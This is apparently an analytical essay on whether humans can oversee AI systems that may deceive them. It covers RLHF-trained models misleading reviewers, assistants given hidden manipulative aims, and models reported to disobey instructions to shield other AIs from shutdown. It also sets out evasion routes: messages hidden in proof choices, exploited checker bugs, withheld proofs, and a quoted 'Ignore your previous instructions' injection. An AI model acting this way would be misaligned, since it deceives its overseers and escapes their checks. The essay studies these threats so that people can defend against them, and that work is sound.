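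The commenter seems right about the presentation, and a developer who noticed that the model couldn't see most of the text would presumably fix it. But raters often judge answers without having read the sources. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper on raters who observe only part of what happens, proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail if developers use it improperly.

The programming result is less vulnerable to the criticism. The training code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they didn't rerun the programming task.

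The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. It has less bearing on whether such answers weaken review, because the human reviewers did have the whole passage and still approved many more of the wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues also accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, though from users' reactions rather than paid raters' judgements. Carroll (2024) described an experiment of this kind in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk given before the critique. Training a model to win a thumbs-up from users raised its reward, but very rarely it also produced harmful replies to vulnerable users, such as one whose stored profile mentioned a drug addiction. A developer who read a random sample of the conversations could easily miss these replies.

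### Assistants told to steer people

Other experimenters have given an AI system a hidden aim and measured whether people follow it. This setup is closer to scheming, although the experimenters supplied the aim.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consider imaginary decisions about money or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants, and rated the options again. One assistant tried to help, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

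In the personal scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful assistant, 42.3% with the manipulative one and 41.5% with the manipulative one that had the tactics. In the financial scenarios, people did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant there, 35.8% in the summary and 28.3% in the results, but both are well below the rate for the manipulative assistants.

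At least three-quarters of the participants in every group found their assistant helpful. Nobody asked them directly whether it had hidden motives, but in the financial scenarios, 13% of those with the plain manipulative assistant and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned signs that it did.

These differences overstate the effect of a hostile assistant compared with having none, because the helpful assistant gave good advice. It moved people to the best financial option in about 32% of cases, while the manipulative ones did so in about 5%. No group decided without an assistant, so the study can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

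Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to invent facts or deceive anybody. A comparison group read cards that were also slanted towards one side, so one-sided information alone couldn't explain any extra effect of the conversation. Afterwards, people could commit real money to their choice.

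The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the effects varied by subject and country. The number of manipulative techniques it used didn't reliably predict whether it succeeded. In Sabour's study, too, adding a list of tactics made little difference to people's final choices. A monitor that scans conversations for known tricks might therefore miss some of the most effective manipulation.

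### More persuasive than champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

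The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. By the same measure, ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters fell short of the AI systems even though they had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them raised their result to 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

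In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting output therefore helps even when people can't vet every possible message, but it only brought the AI down to the level of a skilled human persuader. A fifty-word limit still allows far too many possible messages to establish a worst-case bound.

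Listeners also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied.

Most of the effect on opinions faded, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring for human review, because an approved answer can take effect long before the reviewer reconsiders it.

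### Reviewers who expect deception

Persuading a member of the public is different from misleading a reviewer. Hackenburg's participants gave opinions on questions with no agreed right answer. They weren't told to look for errors, lost nothing by changing their minds, and didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Wen's reviewers had a passage or a program to check, training in the task and a financial reason to be right. They knew that answers could be wrong, but not that the AI's training had adapted some answers to reviewers' habits. Unlike either group, the chess players knew that somebody was trying to make them lose.

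Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, which began in 2002, tested people who were fully warned. He played an AI that wanted to be released and could communicate only by text. The other player, the gatekeeper, had said beforehand that no AI could talk him into releasing it. They talked for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by refusing. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He then played three more for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped.

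Three releases in five games suggest that a warning isn't always enough, even against a human opponent. But the players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what worked or whether it would work on someone with real responsibilities. The gatekeepers had also volunteered for the challenge. Their task was easier than a reviewer's in one respect, because they could refuse everything, while a reviewer has to let good answers through.

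### What might help reviewers

Reviewers might judge answers better with more time or expertise. Three to five readers with no time limit established the correct answers to the passage questions, so careful people can evidently find them, but those readers weren't facing an argument that training had made convincing. Wen and colleagues didn't try longer time limits or compare reviewers of different ability, though they thought the comparison worth studying.

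A second reviewer with different blind spots might also help. If a program needed two approvals and the reviewers erred independently, the share of wrong programs that passed would fall from 47.9% to about 23%. These reviewers all tended to write a few simple tests, so the second one should probably try large or unusual inputs instead.

Some aids have been tested against deliberate attempts to mislead. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so one is always defending a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters and passage questions from the same collection as Wen's. Judges who couldn't read the passage were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful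 Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters instead. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments.

Short debates may not be enough, since an earlier study of two-turn debates found no benefit. Debate also guarantees the judge one adviser who argues for the truth, as the chess games with three advisers did. But if both debaters were copies of one scheming system, they could agree on which flaws not to mention.

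In Khan's experiments, a program also marked whether each quotation appeared in the passage. This protects against invented quotations, whether they come from accident, training or intent, because the program compares text and persuasive writing doesn't affect the comparison. It doesn't catch genuine quotations taken out of context, which is another way Wen's trained models misled reviewers.

Developers can also have an AI write a critique that points out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, including summaries that human writers wrote to be misleading. Wen and colleagues single out this study because most research on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. But the human writers weren't adapting their summaries to the critic, as a scheming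 AI might.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tests two further aids. In one experiment, some participants have to consider an AI's arguments for both possible answers before they discuss the question with it. In the other, people research the claims in an AI's long answer online, and some get guidance from the same AI on how to check the answer. The second experiment uses ordinary answers, so it tests the guidance against error, not deception. An AI that makes honest mistakes might well suggest a search that exposes them, but a scheming AI could direct the reviewer to the claims it knows are true.

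## Answers that a proof checker can verify

Debates, critiques and second reviewers still leave the final judgement to a person, whom a persuasive system can influence. If the answer is a mathematical proof, an ordinary computer program can check it instead.

Someone first writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every expression has an exact meaning. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference against a fixed set of rules and rejects the whole proof if even one inference out of a million breaks a rule. For example, if earlier lines establish that n is even and that every even number has an even square, the kernel accepts the conclusion that n² is even but would reject the conclusion that n² is divisible by 3.

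A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. If the checker's kernel works and the theorem is the one people wanted, a proof from a scheming system is as good as one from an honest mathematician. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay point out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that verifying a proof often takes far less computation than finding it, so people can use a simple program to check proofs from a system far more capable than themselves.

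### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 families, or about 156, come with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

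The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In the Infobae article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about serious errors among those without a Lean proof.

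Human review of those results will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. A 62-page manuscript claims that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If the manuscript's own reasoning and the two results each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

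The formalized results are much easier to check. In one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's main mathematical library, and that someone has already replicated the check.

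Another Lean proof covers the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimization problems are hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, told him the manuscript felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". A journal referee might give up on such a paper, but Lean's kernel can check the formal proof however badly the manuscript is written.

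A large amount of Lean code doesn't always mean that the main result has a formal proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an early survey of the release, lists one family with hundreds of Lean files for its companion results and none for its main theorem.

### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel checks the formal statement exactly as written, which may not be what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A programmer who represents a bank balance as a natural number can therefore get a valid proof, for any account, that it can never be overdrawn.

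An error-prone system might make this mistake by accident, and a reader who knows Lean could spot it. Training that rewards accepted proofs would make the mistake more common, because empty statements are easy to prove. A hostile system that writes its own statements could choose a mismatch that the reader is unlikely to notice. So the risk is greatest with a hostile system, unless people write the statements themselves.

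*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a process in which two reviewers other than the author approve each formal statement, and a digital fingerprint locks it before anyone writes the proof. A tool called the Lean comparator can then confirm that the finished proof establishes that statement. This stops the AI system from changing the statement to suit a proof it has found, but the system can still exploit a mistake in the statement that the reviewers missed.

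A proof checker leaves people with far less to read. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites another release of AI-written results in which the statements that needed human review were a small fraction of the checked proof. In November 2026, a committee of five physicists assessed OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. The Lean code is about a million lines long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee confirmed that the code corresponds to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

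Even so, people can disagree about whether the statement is the right one. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem excludes that kind unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. Woit's objection is about what the theorem means, so no proof checker could settle it.

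### When the paper and the code disagree

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, along with a faulty proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code passed might conclude that the faulty argument was right.

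They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. To bound the first m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker result than the paper states. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the overall problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

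If the system is error-prone, other mathematicians may reuse a step from the paper that nobody has checked. A hostile system could deliberately attach a genuine formal proof to a misleading explanation so that readers trust both. In either case, people should rely only on what has been formally proved.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing in every case, and that this task is even harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. Their result is about handling every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking nine lines about the zeta function.

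*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model judges whether a theorem's statement in a paper matches its statement in code, while ordinary programs check which results have proofs. A mistake by the model can mislabel a theorem but can't make an unproved result count as proved. A hostile model could still mislabel a theorem on purpose, so a person should also read the statements of important results.

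### Bugs in the checker

If a bug in the proof checker let someone prove that 0 = 1, they could prove anything. For example, multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so any two numbers a and b would be equal.

An honest system would rarely trigger such a bug in the checker, and when it did, the resulting theorem might well be obviously absurd. But if developers reward a system for every accepted proof, triggering the bug once by chance could teach it to do so again, which would be a selected error. A scheming system could search for the bug, keep it secret, and use it only to prove a false theorem that people already expect to be true. Bugs in the checker therefore matter much more with a hostile system.

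Sarma and Hay make a similar point about computer algebra programs, which manipulate formulas without proving that each step is valid. Such a program may give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is wrong when n = −1, where the integral is the logarithm of x. An ordinary user will run into this exception occasionally, but a hostile system could arrange its calculation so that it always comes up. Sarma and Hay warn that such flaws could cause accidents or be exploited by a hostile system.

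One suggestion is to have two independently developed systems verify the same result. Lean users can already do this with nanoda, an independent checker that *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) lists among its references. A false proof would then have to exploit both programs, which is much harder unless they contain the same mistake.

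People also have to run the check properly. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and Lean also lets authors add their own axioms. A false axiom is as useful to a hostile system as a bug in the checker, so the person running the check has to rule out both "sorry" and false axioms.

### Messages hidden in valid proofs

A correct proof of the right theorem can still carry a message. If a theorem has 2ᵏ acceptable proofs, the system's choice among them can convey k bits. For example, if a proof uses 20 lemmas (smaller results) that can appear in any order, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. The order alone can then carry 61 bits, enough to leak a 56-bit cipher key.

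A longer proof can hold a much longer hidden message. If one in ten lines of a million-line proof could be written in either of two equally good ways, those choices could encode 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. A later copy of the system might decode the message when it reads the published proof. The system could also address human readers directly in the comments, which the kernel ignores.

This matters only with a hostile system. An error-prone system also picks one proof out of many, but nothing makes its choice a message.

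To stop the system from hiding messages in a proof, a program could check it, publish only "proved" or "not proved", and destroy the proof. Each answer would then carry one bit, as with any yes-or-no oracle. Mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true but not why, a serious loss because they often value a proof for its methods. A less drastic option is for a separate program to rename the variables, sort the lemmas and delete the comments. This removes the easiest ways to hide a message, but the system could still send one by choosing between two different arguments.

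The two verdicts also deserve different amounts of trust. "Proved" is as reliable as the checker and the statement. "Not proved" might mean that the theorem is false, that the system couldn't find a proof, or that it withheld one. A system that can prove 372 theorems and withhold any of the proofs can produce 2³⁷² different sets of verdicts, so the verdicts alone can carry 372 bits. Tightly limiting how much the system can communicate therefore again requires asking few questions and choosing them beforehand.

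### Is a safe provability oracle useful?

Arbital calls this kind of system a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, after the standard axioms of set theory. Its entry on oracles offers no way to save the world with one.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need. In a new field such as AI alignment, much of the work is finding the right definitions and deciding what to prove. If people let the system propose theorems or designs, it gains much more influence, and they must again judge plans they may not understand. This may already be happening in mathematics. Infobae reported that some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when asked about this.

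Sarma and Hay see a more practical use for theorem provers, which can establish that software, including parts of an AI system, behaves as specified. Developers might, for instance, prove that the program between an oracle and its users releases only permitted answers, and only at fixed times. Sarma and Hay noted that industry seldom verified software this way because the proofs were often harder to write than the software.

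AI systems may be changing that. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* cites several 2026 projects that use AI to verify programs. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* reports that the OpenMath project has complete Lean proofs for 84 of the 175 statements in a textbook on solving differential equations by computer. Engineers use these numerical methods to simulate things like bridges and the level of a drug in a patient's blood.

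Verified software would address the weakness Wen and colleagues found when reviewers tried only a few simple tests. The route-finding program that fails on large maps could pass those tests, but no valid proof could show that it works on every map. The specification still has to be complete. If it requires only that the program's route be no longer than any other, a program that always returns an empty route meets it. Training that rewards verified programs might well produce such a program.

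These uses fall far short of what Arbital asks for, but they extend reliable checking well beyond pure mathematics, to any task whose requirements people can state exactly. Many important questions don't meet that condition. A hospital could get a proof that its software never recommends more than the maximum dose, but it would still need clinical trials to find out what the maximum should be.

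## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without a stake in its answers

A proof checker cannot establish whether a new drug will harm a hospital's patients. The hospital needs a forecast, and if an AI system supplies it, the hospital has to worry about the system's goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a forecasting system that has no goals of its own. They call the design Scientist AI and its forecasting part the Predictor. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads this work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

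Many older oracle proposals limit what the system can say, in case it is already hostile. Bengio and colleagues describe that work as an attempt to contain "a fully-formed superintelligence". They instead want to keep hidden goals from forming during training, so that there is no hostile system to contain.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that earlier researchers expected to train oracles by reinforcement, with rewards for good predictions. Such an oracle might lie now to get more computing power later, or steer people towards a world that is easier to predict. The counterfactual oracle avoids part of this problem because it earns rewards only for answers nobody reads, but its reward still depends on events after it answers, whereas the Predictor learns only from records that already exist.

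Bengio and colleagues trace hidden goals to two parts of current training. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like. As evidence that imitation matters, Bengio cites models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds it hard to see how this would help a model earn rewards, but considers protecting one's own kind very human. This explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce the same behaviour.

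### Separating claims from facts

The Predictor's training data contain two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. The Predictor would learn from the Flat Earth Society's website that the society made certain claims in 2025, but nothing directly about the Earth.

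This labelling lets people ask the Predictor separately for the probability that a doctor would call a drug safe and the probability that the drug is safe. An ordinary language model tends to blur the two because it learned to continue what people write.

Most subjects have few verified facts, so the system has to infer what is true from what people say. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If the record is a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training favours probabilities that explain the records well.

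In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a drug prevents migraines, and its maker announces that it works. The maker would announce this 95% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't, so the announcement raises the probability only to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.54), or about 15%. Ten newspapers that copy the announcement add almost no evidence, because they would have copied it either way. If an independent laboratory also reports success, which it would do 80% of the time if the drug worked and 5% of the time if it didn't, the probability rises to about 74%.

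This is Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior, P₀, which gives initial probabilities to different accounts of the world, and adjusts them to fit the dataset, Dₙ. The result is the posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability that y is true given x and all the records. Training minimizes a loss, a number that is zero only if the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every question. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a problem this large, so the Predictor can only approximate it.

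Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if nothing selected it for its effects. An honest answer can still be wrong.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Consequence-invariant training forbids rewarding, penalizing or selecting a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. For example, developers can't try three versions on customers and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best. They may still record what happened and include it in a later predictor's training data, as they would any other event.

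Companies may find this rule hard to follow. If a company drops a version because customers disliked its gloomy forecasts, it has selected for forecasts that please customers, even if it never used customer ratings in training.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose the profit of a fictional company, company 20, depends partly on the published forecast. People could ask the Predictor what the company would earn if they announced a profit of 6, and the correct answer is 7.8. They could also ask about an announcement of 10.5, which would come true. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to announce, using rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the scaffold can pick the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

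Formally, the rule requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of equally likely futures. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor could push the number towards +10 by forecasting "up" when it is below 10 and "down" when it is above. If a predictor fully satisfies this symmetry, any pull it exerts towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10, so it can't steer the number to +10 from every position.

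The symmetry doesn't rule out every kind of steering, because a predictor that always pushes the number towards zero also treats up and down alike. The paper doesn't analyse how many useful symmetries a realistic world would have. It requires only the training process to be symmetric, not the predictor itself, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

### A guardrail that uses the same predictor

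Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. The scaffold then compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the two estimates and withholds the answer if release would increase them by at least a threshold α. If an answer would raise the chance of a mass poisoning from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

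Answers that each raise the risk slightly can all pass the rule for single answers and still create a large risk together. If each of 100 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and the effects add up, the total increase of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the risk from all the answers together. They acknowledge that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the total stays within this limit, and suggest giving each answer a share of a fixed risk budget.

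The guardrail is useful if someone asks an honest Predictor how to build a bomb. It does much less against a scheming Predictor, because the same network produces both the answer and the estimate of its harm. Protection against scheming therefore depends mainly on whether training can produce a scheming Predictor.

### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with never releasing an answer. The paper's central theorem is

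P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. This holds at every step of training, provided that C_bad is finite and training never reaches predictors that had no chance of arising at the start.

If we sorted all possible networks, with their random starting weights, into narrow bands by loss, the networks in each band would match the posterior about equally well. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous networks within a band.

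Suppose that at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training can make dangerous networks up to 1,000 times more common. The bound is then

1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶,

or one training run in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is no reassurance at all.

The proof takes a weighted average. Suppose training leaves the network in band A with probability 70% and in band B with probability 30%. Before training, the dangerous fraction is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in A and 10⁻⁹ in B. Multiplying both by 1,000 makes the overall chance at most 0.7 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. An average can't exceed the worst band's value, so it stays below 10⁻⁶.

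The theorem matters most for a partly trained network, because the bound covers the dangerous states that training might pass through on the way to the honest posterior. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would approach that posterior, and the remaining question would be whether that posterior is safe behind the guardrail.

This bound limits the chance of getting a hostile oracle but offers no protection if one appears anyway, whereas having people vet a short list of answers limits what a hostile oracle can do. The bound's reliability also depends on the two numbers, which Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute directly in practice.

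### Scattered and coordinated mistakes

The authors expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a plan to release a toxin has 20 steps and succeeds only if the guardrail misjudges all of them. If the guardrail has a 10% chance of missing each step, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

Now suppose that one training run in ten produces a network with a flaw that makes it misjudge anything written as a laboratory protocol, and that all 20 steps are written that way. Only the flawed networks miss any steps, and they miss all 20. Each step still has a 10% chance of getting through, but the whole plan now has a 10% chance too.

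The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. If the guardrail misjudged each message independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that it misjudged all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper describes this number as only illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is persuasive mainly because it does assume independence. Neural networks generalize, so one that misjudges a flattering message to one lonely user will probably misjudge similar messages to the others.

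An appendix gives a more careful version of the argument. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, the chance that those m dimensions contain at least a share v of the total squared error is at most

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/s) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − s))]),

where s = m/d is the average share and v is larger than s. With d = 10,000, m = 20 and v = 0.1, this is about 10⁻⁶⁴⁷. However, if related questions share their errors, there may be far fewer independent dimensions. With d = 100 and m = 5, the same formula gives only about 36%. Bengio and colleagues note that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

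The guarantee does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. If the Predictor misplaces a decimal point in a dose and a patient dies, the theorem still holds. A pharmacist who reads every recommended dose offers the opposite protection, because they will catch most misplaced decimal points but may miss an error chosen to fool them. Consequence-invariant training aims to prevent such deliberate errors and leaves ordinary mistakes to other safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on building safety into whole systems, accordingly recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

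Some coordinated mistakes also fall outside the guarantee. Suppose a common solvent causes a disease, but no record in the data connects the two. The honest posterior will underestimate the risk of every plan that uses the solvent, and even a perfect Predictor will approve them all. The theorem defines danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so this Predictor doesn't qualify as dangerous.

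The posterior could also be wrong because the system never considers the right explanation. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an earlier harm bound from Bengio's group, identifies this as one of that bound's main limits. The 2026 argument for accuracy still assumes that at least one available model of the world is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by saying their models can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, and so can express every known scientific theory.

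### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

A random network can't forecast the result of a drug trial. Training gives it this unlikely ability because the loss favours accurate forecasts. Nothing in the loss favours dangerous forecasts, so Bengio and colleagues argue that training could concentrate on dangerous networks only if danger happened to correlate with something the loss does favour.

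Training a network to predict people might also teach it to plan. To forecast what people will do, the network has to represent how they pursue goals, and it might come to use the same mechanisms to pursue a goal of its own. The Scientist AI paper replies that predicting a schemer's behavior is different from scheming, just as a climate model can predict a flood without aiming to cause one.

They also argue that a scheming network would have to give wrong answers about harm, which raises its loss, though perhaps only slightly. If training covers a million equally weighted safety questions and the network is completely wrong on 20 of them, its average squared error rises by only 0.00002. The loss therefore does little to exclude a network that lies rarely and selectively. The authors rely instead on the claim that few of the networks with the same loss are wrong on exactly the 20 questions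 that matter.

That claim is weaker if the mistakes share a common cause. Suppose only one random network in 10²⁰ would misjudge all 20 steps of the toxin plan, but 1% of training runs produce a general flaw that leads to all 20 mistakes. Training then makes dangerous networks 10¹⁸ times more common than they are among random networks, so C_bad is at least 10¹⁸ and the bound is at least 1%. The theorem is still true, but it no longer shows that the danger is negligible.

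Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a dangerous result would be "astronomically unlikely", partly because developers can add random noise during training. The paper, however, says that the effect of noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

Researchers could test the assumption by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell or C_bad is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers could also check whether measurements available during training, such as how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, can identify dangerous predictors. If these measurements can, the features they measure might also make training favor dangerous predictors.

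R_shell is especially hard to test because it describes random starting networks that happen to forecast as well as trained ones, and these are too rare to find by drawing networks at random. The authors suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how common rare states are.

### Would a hidden optimizer show itself?

A network might internally represent a plan as harmful and still report that it's safe. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a network to report these internal beliefs. It's hard because developers usually have no labels for them. They can train the network to match people's answers, but a network that has learned to predict those answers gets the same score as one that reports its beliefs.

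Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by having the Explainer write its reasoning as ordinary statements. To judge a laboratory protocol, the Explainer might propose "this step concentrates the toxin" and "the buyer has no licence". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities determine the final answer. If the network gives the toxin statement a probability of 95% but still rates the protocol as safe, the numbers conflict and the loss goes up. To avoid this penalty, a false explanation has to be consistent with all the network's other outputs.

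The authors expect that if a hidden goal influenced the answers and the network could put that goal into words, the goal would appear in some of the Explainer's samples. A reviewer would still have to find it. If it appears in one sample in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 100 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

Beliefs that the network can't express in words might not appear in its explanations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, but say a hidden optimizer would still have to produce many coordinated errors, which their bound makes unlikely. This reply depends on the same estimates of R_shell and C_bad, so the explanations don't provide a separate guarantee.

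In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the narrower claim that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That could be enough for a guardrail if withheld knowledge shows up as uncertainty and the guardrail blocks uncertain cases. But a forecaster that has specific knowledge of a coming accident and reports only the usual low accident rate would get past the guardrail without appearing to lie.

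### Who prepares the data?

The paper assumes that nobody has chosen the data to make the posterior cause harm. It describes such an attack as difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but excludes it from the analysis.

The labels offer some protection. If an attacker publishes 1,000 pages claiming that a poison is harmless, the Predictor learns only that the claim appears on 1,000 pages, and a campaign of lies may explain those pages better than the claim being true. The labels may also help against instructions hidden in documents. The system would treat "Ignore your previous instructions" as a record of what a document contained, and it has no reason to obey a record.

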